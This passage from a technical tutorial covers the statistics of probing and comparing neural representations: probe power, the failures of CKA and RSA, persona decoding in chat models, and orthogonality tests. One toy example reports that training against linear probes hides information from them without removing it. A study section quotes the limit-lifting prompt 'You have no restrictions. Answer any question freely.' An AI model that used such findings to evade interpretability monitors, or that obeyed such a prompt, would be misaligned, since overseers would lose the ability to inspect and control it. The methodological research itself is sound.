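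A separate comparison matched the model's written reasoning to a description of each kind and was right 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. Sahoo and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses a largely uniform strategy, but over several hundred answers a gap that large is well beyond chance.

The study gives no reason to attribute the perfect score to reasoning, but it also doesn't show that the layer lacks a code for reasoning. Settling that would require different data, with several datasets for each kind of reasoning and some reserved entirely for testing. Keeman's test on stories without emotion words followed a similar plan.

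### Categories that come as a package

Sometimes the confound is part of the subject matter, so no choice of dataset can remove it completely. In 23 × 17 = 391, the units digits give 3 × 7 = 21, which fixes both the last digit of the answer (1) and the carry (2). A probe for the carry can therefore succeed by reading the 21.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied 108 such quantities in two-digit addition and multiplication. They tested each quantity at five layers in each of three language models, for a total of 1,620 cells. They read the activations at the final equals sign and averaged them for each value of a quantity. A cell counted as decodable if the averages differed along at least one direction by more than would be expected with shuffled labels. This test detects a difference in averages but doesn't measure prediction on held-out problems.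 With 2,751 to 9,963 problems for each model and task, even a very small difference can pass.

By this standard, 1,445 of the 1,620 cells, or 89 percent, were decodable. Another 155 were not tested because too few of their values had the required 30 problems, and only 20 failed. Because 99 percent of the tested cells passed, the test cannot identify which quantities a model computes with.

The decoded directions also overlapped heavily. For each pair of quantities, Kumar and colleagues measured the angle between the closest directions of the two subspaces and compared it with random subspaces of the same size. Depending on the model and task, 78 to 91 percent of pairs were clearly closer than chance. The team then fitted curved shapes, such as helices, to the activations and removed the directions of related quantities. For 81 percent of the 1,330 shapes they could judge, removal did not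 strengthen the evidence for the shape, so they counted the shape as inherited from a related quantity. Only 46 cells met all four of their criteria: decodability, a clear shape, a shape of its own, and an effect on the answer.

An analyst can partly separate such quantities by holding one fixed. Among problems whose answer ends in 1, the carry still varies (3 × 7 = 21, 9 × 9 = 81), so a probe trained and tested only on these cannot use the last digit. Holding both factors' units digits fixed does not help, because they determine the carry.

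### When a probe misses a category that is there

The most common reason for a null result is too few examples. With 50 positive and 50 negative test examples, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 0.058, so anything below about 0.60 is compatible with guessing. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered", not as "unbiased". Their formula gives about 2.9/(AUC − 0.5)² as the number of test examples needed to detect a given AUC 90 percent of the time at the 5 percent level. For an AUC of 0.55, that is roughly 1,140, or 2,240 with their wider standard error. Both figures assume the best possible probe, so a fitted probe needs more.

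Inputs that contain no trace of the category lower the score further. In Hai and Li's study, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUC of 1.000 when every sentence mentioned a group, but no probe could exceed 0.755 when only 30 percent did. If one positive and one negative sentence are drawn at random from that second set, both mention a group in 9 percent of draws and exactly one does in 42 percent. A perfect probe ranks all of these pairs correctly. In the remaining 49 percent, neither sentence mentions a group, so the probe can only guess and gets half of them right. The highest possible AUC is therefore 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755.

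The analyst may also be probing the wrong layer. When 30 percent of sentences mentioned a group, the last layer was never the best in the two models that Hai and Li scanned completely, and layer 1 or 2 was the best in five of eight cases. Lee and colleagues report that sentiment probes do best in the middle layers. The choice of token also matters. Sahoo and colleagues found accuracy near chance in the early layers, but all their prompts end with the same words, so the last token starts out nearly identical in every prompt and differs only after attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Scanning over layers and token positions guards against both problems, provided the shuffled runs repeat the scan.

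Finally, the representation may encode the category nonlinearly. A 2026 puzzle for students of AI safety uses a small network that detects eight features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or a country. The network is more than 95 percent accurate on every feature. In a hidden layer of 64 units, linear probes reach an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven features but 0.487 for country. A small nonlinear probe reaches 0.987 for country.

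The network stores both features on the same axis, as four made-up positions illustrate:

| Text mentions | Position on the axis | Position squared |
|---|---|---|
| Food, no country | +3 | 9 |
| Food and a country | +1 | 1 |
| A country, no food | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 9 |

The sign gives the food feature. As in Case C, the average is 0 both with and without a country, so a linear probe for country fails, but the square separates the two groups exactly. In the real network, the squared projection onto the food probe's direction predicts country with an AUC of 0.976. The two features are practically independent in the 1,500 texts, so correlated labels don't explain this result.

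A quadratic probe on the first eight principal components detects the code with an AUC of 0.973, and its dominant axis has a cosine of 0.87 with the food direction. The length of the whole activation vector gives an AUC of only 0.79. In another version of the network, training penalized any linear trace of country. A linear probe then had an AUC of 0.519 and a nonlinear probe 0.974, so training against linear probes can make information unreadable to them without removing it.

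### Planting a signal to measure power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives 0.8 as the usual minimum and estimates power by simulation. For a probe, the simulation can use the real representations:

1. Shuffle the labels, which destroys any real signal.
2. Pick a direction, and move each point a distance ε along it if its new label is +1, or against it if the label is −1.
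3. Run the entire procedure, including the test against further shuffles, and note whether it detects the planted signal.
4. Repeat a few hundred times. The share of detections is the power at that ε.
5. Raise ε until the share reaches 90 percent.

If the noise along the direction has standard deviation σ and is independent of the noise elsewhere, the best possible AUC is Φ(√2 · ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An ε of 0.09σ gives an AUC of 0.55. A planted shift measures power only for linear codes, so testing whether a nonlinear probe would have caught something like Case C requires planting a product instead.

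*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) includes a benchmark of this kind, with 200 simulated datasets per setting. With 10,000 examples, a planted gain had to reach about 0.003 to 0.005 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) for one of its two statistics to detect it 80 percent of the time, and about 0.003 nats for the other. The largest gain in one set of real linear-probe results was 0.0021 nats, too small for either statistic to detect reliably.

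The size of the planted signal also limits what a negative result can rule out. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested whether 15 measurements of a network's internals help find another, independently trained network that will respond similarly to a change in training. The measurements improved the matches by 16.1 percent, but 30 percent of placebo runs did at least as well. Truong then planted signals of increasing strength. The test reliably detected signals of 0.710 or more, on a scale where the real measurements scored 0.092. Truong argues that insensitivity is therefore unlikely to explain the negative result. That holds for signals above the threshold, but the test could have missed one as weak as 0.092.

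### How much a failed probe should count

Power determines how far a failed probe should change anyone's mind. If the category is present at the planted strength, the probe fails with probability 1 − power. If it is absent, the probe fails with probability 1 − α, where α is the false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule:

odds of presence after a failure = odds before × (1 − power)/(1 − α)

With α at 5 percent, this gives:

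| Power | A failed probe multiplies the odds by | A 50 percent probability of presence becomes | A successful probe multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10/0.95 = 0.11 | 10% | 18 |
| 80% | 0.20/0.95 = 0.21 | 17% | 16 |
| 50% | 0.50/0.95 = 0.53 | 34% | 10 |
| 20% | 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 | 46% | 4 |

At 20 percent power, a failed probe is very weak evidence that the category is absent. Someone who was 80 percent sure that the category was present should still be 77 percent sure after the failure. If the probe had 90 percent power, their confidence should fall to 30 percent.

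"Present" here means at the strength and in the form that the analyst planted, so a failed probe does little to lower the odds of a weaker or nonlinear code. The analyst also cannot simply multiply the factors from several failures on the same data, because the probes share noise and blind spots. α covers only false alarms that arise by chance. The probe of Sahoo and colleagues passed its shuffle test easily, but the factor of 18 would not help determine whether the probe had detected reasoning or the dataset.

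## Comparing decodability with overall similarity

A probe tests for one category, while a similarity score summarizes how a system arranges all its inputs. Keeman's probe could therefore detect emotions that made no difference to the average cosine similarity. For the most common scores, a short calculation shows how much the two measures disagree.

### Three ways to score similarity

The simplest method predicts each test input's label from its cosine neighbors, the k training inputs whose representations have the highest cosine similarity to its own. The prediction is the most common label among them. If the category shapes the layout of the representations, neighbors tend to share a label.

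Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts with a table of the dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs. The analyst makes a second table from another system, or from the labels (0 if the pair shares a label, 1 if not), and correlates the two tables. The units of the two systems don't have to correspond, so neuroscientists often use RSA to compare brains with models.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of dissimilarities. After subtracting each unit's mean, the analyst computes the inner product K_ab between the responses to inputs a and b, and L_ab in the same way for the second system. The score is

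CKA = Σ K_ab L_ab / √(Σ K_ab² · Σ L_ab²)

where the sums cover all pairs. It is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as one long list. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either representation leaves it unchanged.

In Case B, where the response is (10s, c, noise), both RSA with squared distances and CKA give a score of 0.01 between the responses and c. Cosine neighbors do better, but only because the toy system has eight different responses, so the nearest neighbors are exact duplicates. With 1,000 more noise units, this advantage disappears. The noise then adds about 2,000 to the squared distance between two inputs, varying by about 63 from pair to pair, while a difference in c adds only 4. If two inputs have the same s as the test input but only one shares its c, that one is closer only about 52 percent of the time. A probe with enough training data avoids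 the problem by giving the noise units weights close to zero.

### Why a perfect fit can score 0.01

We subtract each unit's mean over the n inputs. Each input then has one coordinate on each principal component. The n coordinates on component i, scaled to length 1, form the list u_i, and λ_i is the variance along that component. The list of labels, y, is also centered and scaled to length 1, so u_i·y is the correlation between component i and the label.

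The lists u_i are at right angles to one another, so their squared correlations with the label simply add up. The share of the label's variance that a linear regression explains is

linear fit = Σ (u_i·y)²

where the sum covers every component with some variance. The λ_i do not appear, so a component counts equally whether its variance is large or tiny.

For CKA, the table of inner products is K = n Σ λ_i u_i u_iᵀ, and the table for the label is L = y yᵀ. Multiplying matching entries and adding gives yᵀKy = n Σ λ_i (u_i·y)². The length of K is n√(Σλ_i²) and the length of L is 1, so

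CKA with the label = Σ λ_i (u_i·y)² / √(Σ λ_i²)

Here each squared correlation is weighted by its component's variance. The table below shows the effect for three components with variances 100, 10 and 1.

| Where the label lies | Linear fit | Share of variance the label accounts for | CKA with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely on the first component | 1 | 90% | 0.995 |
| Entirely on the second | 1 | 9% | 0.10 |
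| Entirely on the third | 1 | 0.9% | 0.01 |
| Weakly on the first (squared correlation 0.1), otherwise unreadable | 0.1 | 9% | 0.10 |

The second and fourth labels have the same CKA, although a linear regression predicts one perfectly and barely predicts the other. CKA alone therefore cannot show how readable a category is.

CKA with a label also equals the label's share of the variance times Σλ_i/√(Σλ_i²). That factor is the same for every label on a given layer, so comparing two labels' CKA scores there means comparing their shares of the variance.

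When there are at least as many components as inputs, the linear fit is 1 for any label, even a random one, so it needs to be scored on held-out data.

By the same arithmetic, a category can have very little effect on the CKA between two whole systems. Suppose we compare Case B, which holds c perfectly, with Case D, which responds to the same inputs but holds no information about c. They share only the first coordinate, so their CKA is 100² / (100² + 1 + 1) = 0.9998. An analyst who saw only this score would probably conclude that the systems represent the same things.

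*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes similar behavior in real networks. Ding and colleagues removed low-variance principal components from representations, and CKA barely changed even when the removal significantly reduced a probe's accuracy. Before interpreting a CKA score, an analyst can remove the differences between the category's averages from a copy of the representation and compute CKA between the copy and the original. In Case B this gives 0.99995, so losing c completely could lower the score by at most 0.00005.

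### What each score penalizes

Harvey and colleagues derived CKA and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for pairs of directions along which two systems' responses correlate most strongly, from a single decoding problem. A readout with weights w tries to reproduce a target z, which is a list of one value for each of M inputs. The best weights maximize

(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ (a × mean square of the readout + b × sum of squared weights)

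The first penalty, a, limits how active the readout is, like the energy a neuron needs to fire. The second, b, limits the size of the weights, like the resources needed to build strong synapses. CCA uses only a, and CKA uses only b.

If the target lies entirely on a component with variance λ, the best readout reproduces the target multiplied by λ/(aλ + b):

| Score | a | b | Readout strength at variance 100 | At variance 10 | At variance 1 |
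|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Both penalties equally | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| CCA | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An output of ±1 needs a weight of only 0.1 on a component with variance 100, but a weight of 1 on a component with variance 1. A penalty on the weights is therefore larger for readouts that use low-variance components. The penalty on activity depends only on the output, so the component's variance makes no difference. Both scores are the normalized average agreement between the two systems' readouts over random targets.

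When one of the two "systems" is a single label, the CCA score is exactly the linear fit, Σ(u_i·y)². However, CCA gives a component of pure noise as much weight as one that carries a category. It also fails when there are few inputs. According to Davari and colleagues, earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues showed that any score unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same result for all representations with at least as many units as inputs. A probe that fits any labels perfectly in training has the same problem. Using both penalties is a compromise, but the analyst has to choose the balance between them.

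Someone who cares about one category can compare two systems' readouts for that single fixed target instead of averaging over random targets. Harvey and colleagues suggest that this may suit hypothesis-driven work. With c as the target and the CCA penalty, two Case B systems would score 1, while a Case B system and a Case D system would score 0 despite an overall CKA of 0.9998.

### An easy answer and a hard one

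Ordinary training can produce large differences of this kind. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the easy answer accounted for about ten times as much variance as the hard one, although the networks learned both equally well. The easy answer's CKA with the last hidden layer must therefore also be roughly ten times as high.

Lampinen and colleagues traced the difference to several causes. The networks learned the easy answer almost immediately, and its variance kept growing long afterward, especially while they were learning the hard one. Training a network on the hard answer first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

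The number of ways to compute the hard answer also matters. A network can compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on" as "at least one but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The answer alone doesn't account for the different intermediate patterns these routes produce. In networks that had learned the hard answer first, the gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance due to every pattern of the hard answer's four inputs.

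Rare properties also accounted for less variance than common ones, partly because a property present in a share p of the inputs has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.09 at 10 percent.

The bias toward easy properties has exceptions. In one set of experiments on images, shape accounted for the most variance in networks with residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), even though these networks learned shape most slowly and color fastest. Small networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had a slight bias toward the harder property. An analyst therefore has to measure a category's share of the variance and cannot infer it from the category's difficulty.

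These differences can make RSA rank networks in the wrong order. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks that gave both the easy and the hard answer with networks trained on only one. The two-answer networks looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones. Even the hard-only networks did not look particularly similar to one another. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance gave qualitatively similar results.

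A similar problem affects the noise ceiling, the highest similarity that two noisy measurements of the same thing would show. Neuroscientists often estimate it by how well one person's or animal's responses predict another's, and treat it as the best score a model could reach. In the experiments, networks trained on several hard answers were more similar to networks trained on several easy answers than to one another. A model could therefore reach the ceiling without solving the task that the subjects solve.

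Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a different metric alone would fix this. A metric that ignored variance would give equal weight to many components that are only noise. In their simple network, which has two outputs, at most two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the output.

### Thirty personas in three chat models

In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared probes with cosine neighbors on the same activations of three language models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3). They wrote 30 personas that varied in formality, expertise, emotion and field of interest. Each model played every persona in 20 conversations of 15 turns, four on each of five topics, which made 600 conversations per model. The category was the persona the model was playing, and the representation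 was the activation at the last token before each reply.

All scores are AUCs on conversations kept out of training, averaged over the 30 personas. Sun and colleagues also computed nearest neighbors by cosine similarity in two ten-dimensional subspaces, one derived from the weights of the trained probe, which used the labels, and one made up of the first ten principal components.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
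|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine neighbors, all dimensions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine neighbors, ten dimensions from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine neighbors, first ten principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

On Qwen and Mistral, cosine neighbors did only slightly better than chance at identifying a persona that a linear probe could partly decode. Keeping the ten dimensions from the probe closed 59 to 69 percent of the gap between the two methods. Keeping the ten directions of greatest variance made cosine neighbors slightly worse, so reducing the number of dimensions alone did not help. But the persona signal is not strictly orthogonal to the high-variance directions, because Llama's first ten components alone gave 0.749.

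Standard corrections did not remove the gap. Centering the activations changed the cosine scores by less than 0.005, and removing up to 25 leading principal components left the scores about the same or slightly lower. A few dominant dimensions therefore cannot fully explain the gap. The combined effect of many smaller ones, like the 1,000 noise units above, seems more likely.

A system prompt defines each persona, and conversations with the same persona appear in both the training and the test data. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the prompt's wording rather than the character. Cosine neighbors could also match on that wording, so this does not undermine the comparison between the two methods, but it limits what the probe's score shows about personas.

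Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 single sentences from SST-5, a dataset with five levels of sentiment. They describe the mismatch as absent there, though the probe still beat cosine neighbors by 0.029 to 0.091, compared with 0.18 to 0.23 for personas. The benefit of the probe's subspace did disappear, with the cosine score changing by −0.024 for Llama, +0.013 for Qwen and −0.063 for Mistral. For the personas' five emotions, the corresponding gains were 0.095, 0.130 and 0.154, and they were still 0.081, 0.046 and 0.077 when the team reduced the persona data to about 1,000 activations.

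The number of classes therefore doesn't explain the contrast, and the amount of data explains only part of it. The smaller initial gap could also contribute. Sun and colleagues argue against this because a smaller gap would predict a smaller gain, not a loss. But projecting onto a few imperfectly estimated directions also discards information, which can easily outweigh a small gain. The two tasks also differ in the number of turns, whether they have a system prompt, and the dependence between examples, and the study does not separate these factors.

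Two of the criteria the team set in advance were not met. The benefit of the probe's subspace was supposed to change by no more than 0.05 between the first and last turns, but Llama's changed by 0.053. Accuracy within a fixed subspace was supposed to stay within 0.03, but it fell from 0.942 to 0.871 for Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 for Mistral. The share of the activations' squared length in this subspace hardly changed, so the personas became harder to tell apart without the activity moving elsewhere. With only the 600 activations from the first turn, the probe's subspace did not help Qwen (−0.005) or Mistral (−0.003), so the main result for these two models depends on pooling many turns.

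Sun and colleagues recommend reporting all four scores in the table. The probe shows whether the category is linearly readable, and the gap between the two subspaces shows whether the signal lies mainly outside the directions of greatest variance.

### A shift that leaves CKA unchanged

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, used CKA to study how system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's message, affect a language model's activations. They ran 100 queries through 17 models with 20 system prompts of five types: minimal, persona, safety, format and domain. For each query and layer, they computed the CKA between the tokens' activations with and without the system prompt. They counted a layer as modified if the average CKA was below 0.95.

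Persona prompts modified about 50 percent of layers and format prompts about 45 percent, but safety prompts modified only 7 percent, close to the 5 percent for minimal prompts. Yet in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, a linear probe identified the type of prompt with an average accuracy of 97.8 percent, compared with 21 percent for guessing. The probe was at least 85 percent accurate at every layer, while CKA ranged from 0.88 to 1.0. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode safety prompts without deeply acting on them.

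The two methods received different information, however. The probe's input was the difference between the activations with and without the prompt. CKA subtracts the average over tokens from each set of activations before comparing them, which removes any shift that is the same for every token. Suppose one unit responds to three tokens with 1, 2 and 6, and a system prompt raises these to 6, 7 and 11. After centering, both sets become −2, −1 and 3, so CKA is 1, while the probe receives a difference of 5 for every token. If safety prompts shifted all tokens equally in one direction and persona prompts shifted them equally in another, a probe could identify the prompt type perfectly while CKA stayed at 1.

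A constant shift can still change what a model does. Activation steering, for example, often works by adding a fixed vector to the activations. Usama and Chang discuss steering as a possible deeper intervention and predict that it should change CKA more than any system prompt does. But if the vector is the same for every token, it does not change CKA at the layer where it is added, so any effect on CKA could appear only in later layers.

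CKA is also insensitive to small changes of other kinds. Usama and Chang prove that if a prompt changes the centered activations X by a matrix E, CKA drops by at most about 2‖E‖²/‖XᵀX‖, where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. When E is small, halving it cuts the drop to about a quarter, because CKA is a cosine and a cosine changes slowly near its maximum. A score of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees between the two tables of inner products.

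The 0.95 cutoff for counting a layer as modified is also strict. Two halves of the data under the same prompt had an average CKA of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the cutoff is about 16 standard deviations below the average (the paper gives 300). A layer with a CKA of 0.98 counts as unmodified even though it is nearly 6 standard deviations below the average.

The same insensitivity affects another of the study's conclusions. Usama and Chang compared safety prompts with the prompt "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." The layer-by-layer CKA profiles had an average correlation of 0.997, which they interpret as evidence that both kinds of instruction use the same internal pathways. But CKA measures how much the arrangement of the activations changes, not the direction. A small change E and its opposite, −E, lower CKA by almost the same amount, so two prompts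 with opposite effects could have nearly identical profiles.

The probe may also have reached its score simply by learning to recognize individual prompts instead of types. The data contained only 19 different prompts, about four of each type, and Usama and Chang report no test on prompts that the probe had never seen. Their data do show that information about the system prompt reaches every layer. But neither CKA nor a probe measures the models' output, so these methods can't show whether the models act on that information.

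### The average firing rate

Neuroscientists often summarize the activity of a population of neurons by its average firing rate, which is even simpler than a similarity score. If two neurons fire at 12 and 8 spikes per second for a face and at 8 and 12 for a house, the average is 10 in both cases, but subtracting the second rate from the first gives +4 for the face and −4 for the house. The category lies along the direction (1, −1), at right angles to the average-rate direction (1, 1).

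*Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* (Zhang, Rungratsameetaweemana and Wang, 2026) reports this pattern in V4, a mid-level visual area. Two monkeys saw a picture of a face or a house and then searched an array of 11 pictures for another example of the same category. The researchers selected V4 neurons that did not individually distinguish faces from houses and reduced their joint activity to three dimensions. They split this space into the axis along which the average firing rate changes and the plane at right angles to it. Activity in the plane reliably separated faces from houses, but activity along the axis did not.

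They found the same difference when they compared search targets with distractors, in neurons that did not individually respond to that distinction. Activity in the plane separated the two even before the monkey looked at the picture. The pattern of similarities among pictures while the cue was visible also persisted into the delay that followed, mainly in the plane and not along the average-rate axis. RSA can therefore detect a category outside the average rate if the analyst applies it to the right subspace.

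The method favors the plane over the axis because the plane has two dimensions rather than one, and because the technique that reduced the data to three dimensions used the category labels to choose them. Some separation could therefore appear by chance unless the analyst tests it on responses that weren't used to choose the dimensions. Selecting neurons with no individual preference also means the average rate probably won't separate the categories. The result shows that finding no difference in average firing rate is weak evidence that category information is absent, but it doesn't show how much of V4's category information lies in the plane.

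### When CKA is too low or too high

CKA between two systems can also be very low even when the same probe works on both. Davari and colleagues proved that moving some of the points in a copy of a representation far enough in one direction can greatly reduce its CKA with the original. If the points form two linearly separable classes, one class can move in a direction that preserves the boundary between them and its margins. A single outlier can also greatly reduce CKA. In Case B with 10,000 inputs, moving one point very far away lowers the CKA between the original and the copy to about 0.0001, although a fixed probe still classifies the other 9,999 points exactly as before. A very low CKA is therefore a reason to check for outliers before drawing conclusions about any category.

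The opposite error occurs when a category that both systems represent strongly produces a high similarity score that hides their differences. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) reports that when a set of pictures covers many categories, CKA between vision models mostly reflects their agreement about those categories rather than about individual pictures. The lowest-capacity models had the highest mutual CKA, which the paper attributes to small models having little room for anything beyond the categories that every competent classifier must separate. When the test pictures showed only dog breeds, disagreements between different kinds of model became visible.

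For example, two systems of type A both respond with 10c in the first coordinate, but their noise is unrelated. Their CKA is 0.9998 over all inputs but close to 0 among inputs with c = +1.

Restricting the inputs can also raise the CKA with a category that accounts for little of the variance. In Case B, the CKA with c is 0.01 because s dominates the variance. If the analyst keeps only inputs with s = +1, the first coordinate becomes constant and the remaining two have equal variance, so the CKA with c rises to 1/√2, or about 0.71. The same restriction leaves the CKA with c at 0 in Case D.

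## Checking that a measured right angle is real

To claim that a category is orthogonal to something specific, an analyst has to estimate the category's direction or subspace and measure the angle. The measured angle is often close to 90° for reasons unrelated to how the system organizes the category.

### Measuring the angle

The cosine of the angle between two directions u and v is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

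cos θ = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84°. The squared cosine is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which in this case is 1 percent.

Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions in the two subspaces that are at right angles to the first pair, and so on. To compute the angles, the analyst puts k orthogonal unit vectors from each subspace in the columns of two matrices, U and V. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles.

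For example, suppose a system has four units. Subspace A is the plane of the first two units, and subspace B is the plane spanned by (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Of the four inner products between their directions, one is 0.8 and the rest are 0, so the principal angles are 37° and 90°. The mean squared cosine summarizes both angles as (0.64 + 0)/2 = 0.32.

Two random k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space have an average score of k/n, which is 0.5 here. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used the same score on groups of 15 words and subtracted the chance average of k/15. The first principal angle needs a baseline even more, because in 100 dimensions the closest directions of two random 20-dimensional subspaces are only about 40° apart.

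The alignment index also takes variance into account. It is the variance of B's responses that falls inside A, divided by the most any subspace of the same size could capture. If B's responses have variance 9 along (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and 1 along (0, 0, 0, 1), the index is (9 × 0.64 + 1 × 0)/10 = 0.58. Swapping the variances gives 0.64/10 = 0.06, although the two planes and their principal angles are the same.

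### Right angles by chance

Most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. If one direction is the first axis and the other is a random unit vector in d dimensions, the cosine between them is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is favored, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

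For a layer with 4,096 units, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.016, and 95 percent of random pairs are within 1.8° of a right angle. For a recording of 30 neurons, the standard deviation is 0.18, and 95 percent of random pairs are between 69° and 111°. An angle of 85° is therefore unremarkable in the recording, but in the layer it is more than five standard deviations from chance, which is evidence that the two directions share something.

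This formula assumes the directions are equally likely to point anywhere. Directions estimated from real data tend to follow the high-variance components, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than the number of units. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) reports an effective rank of 95 for the 768-dimensional embeddings of CLIP, an image model. The standard deviation for directions drawn from such data would be about 0.10 rather than 0.036.

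Real embeddings can also have a positive baseline. In *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, Luisto (2025) computed the average cosine between token input embeddings in several older language models. It was 0.02 for roberta-base, 0.27 for GPT-2 and 0.53 for DistilBERT, all of which have 768 dimensions. If each GPT-2 vector is the sum of a shared vector and a part of its own, the shared vector accounts for about 27 percent of the squared length. A cosine of 0.05 between two GPT-2 tokens would then be four standard deviations below average. Subtracting the average embedding removes this baseline, and so does taking the difference between two category averages, because the shared vector cancels.

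### Right angles from noise

An estimated direction is the true direction plus noise. In a high-dimensional space the noise is nearly orthogonal to everything else, so it makes the vector longer without adding to its inner product with other vectors. This shrinks every cosine toward 0.

The split-half cosine measures how much. The analyst estimates the same direction separately from two halves of the data and takes the cosine between the two estimates. If the true direction has length 1 and the noise has squared length a, the split-half cosine is about 1/(1 + a). The cosine between two different directions shrinks by the square root of this factor for each of them, so

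observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two split-half cosines. Suppose the observed cosine is 0.24, which is 76°, and the split-half cosines are 0.25 and 0.36. The square root of their product is 0.3, and 0.24/0.3 = 0.8, so the true angle is about 37°.

The formula requires all three cosines to come from the same amount of data. If the 0.24 came from the full dataset, it was less noisy than the cosines from the halves, so the correction should be smaller. The reliability of a full-data estimate is 2r/(1 + r), which raises 0.25 and 0.36 to 0.40 and 0.53. The corrected cosine is then 0.52, or 59°.

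The two estimates must also have independent noise. If both come from the same trials, shared noise can raise or lower their cosine, so estimating one category's direction from the first half of the trials and the other's from the second half is safer. Correction also magnifies sampling error. Dividing the observed cosine by 0.3 increases its uncertainty from 0.05 to 0.17.

### Testing against perfect alignment

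A standard significance test starts from the hypothesis that a cosine is 0, so noisy data tend to leave that hypothesis standing. Someone who wants to show that two directions differ should start from the opposite hypothesis, that the true cosine is 1 and only noise has lowered it. The observed cosine should then be close to the noise ceiling. One way to test this is as follows:

1. Split the trials at random into two halves, and estimate both categories' directions in each half.
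2. Compute the two split-half cosines. The square root of their product is the noise ceiling.
3. Compute the cosine between the first category's direction in one half and the second category's direction in the other.
4. Resample the trials within each half many times to find out how much these values vary.
5. Reject perfect alignment only if the cosine between categories is reliably below the ceiling.

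A similarity below the ceiling shows that the directions are not identical, but they could still be only 40° apart. Showing that they are orthogonal also requires comparing the similarity with the value expected by chance.

Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2022), in *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space*, used a null hypothesis of 1 when they compared how monkeys' neurons encode the value of offers on the left and right of a screen. They drew 1,000 resamples from the same trials instead of splitting the trials, and computed the ceiling by comparing the left direction in one resample with the left direction in another, and likewise for the right.

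Two such resamples have many trials in common, so they share noise as well as signal, which makes the ceiling too high. Suppose the noise in the full-data estimate has the same squared length as the signal, and resampling adds the same amount again. Two left estimates then share two thirds of their squared length, which gives a cosine of 0.67. If the true left and right directions are perfectly aligned, a left and a right estimate share only the signal, which gives a cosine of 0.33. The test would then wrongly show a difference between the directions. This error is small when there is little noise, and it disappears if the estimates being compared come from separate halves of the trials.

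### Right angles from a change of coordinates

An angle also depends on how the analyst scales the axes. Whitening subtracts the mean and rescales the data so that every principal component has a variance of 1. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes whitening as a choice of metric. The ordinary inner product of two whitened vectors equals xᵀΣ⁻¹y, where x and y are the centered vectors before whitening and Σ is the covariance matrix.

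Suppose two units have variances of 100 and 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are 11° apart. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, which gives the orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Whitening can also remove a right angle, since (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal before whitening and 169° apart after it.

Whitening gives low-variance components as much weight as high-variance ones. In the image models that *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* examines, the leading components account for 66 to 69 percent of the average squared length before whitening. After whitening, their share in CLIP falls to 95/768, or 12 percent. The other components, which contributed about a third before, now account for 88 percent, and any noise in them gains weight too.

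### The dispute over animals and mammals

Whitening is central to a dispute about how language models represent hierarchies of concepts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025, first released in 2024), Park, Choe and colleagues studied unembedding vectors, which a model compares with its final state to score each possible next token. They argued that the vector for a general concept, such as "animal", is orthogonal to the vector you get by subtracting it from the vector for a more specific concept, such as "mammal".

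The argument starts from the premise that adding the animal vector to the model's state should make animal words more likely without favoring some animals over others. Every animal word must then have the same inner product with the animal vector. The mammal vector must also have that inner product with the animal vector, so the difference between the two vectors is at right angles to the animal vector.

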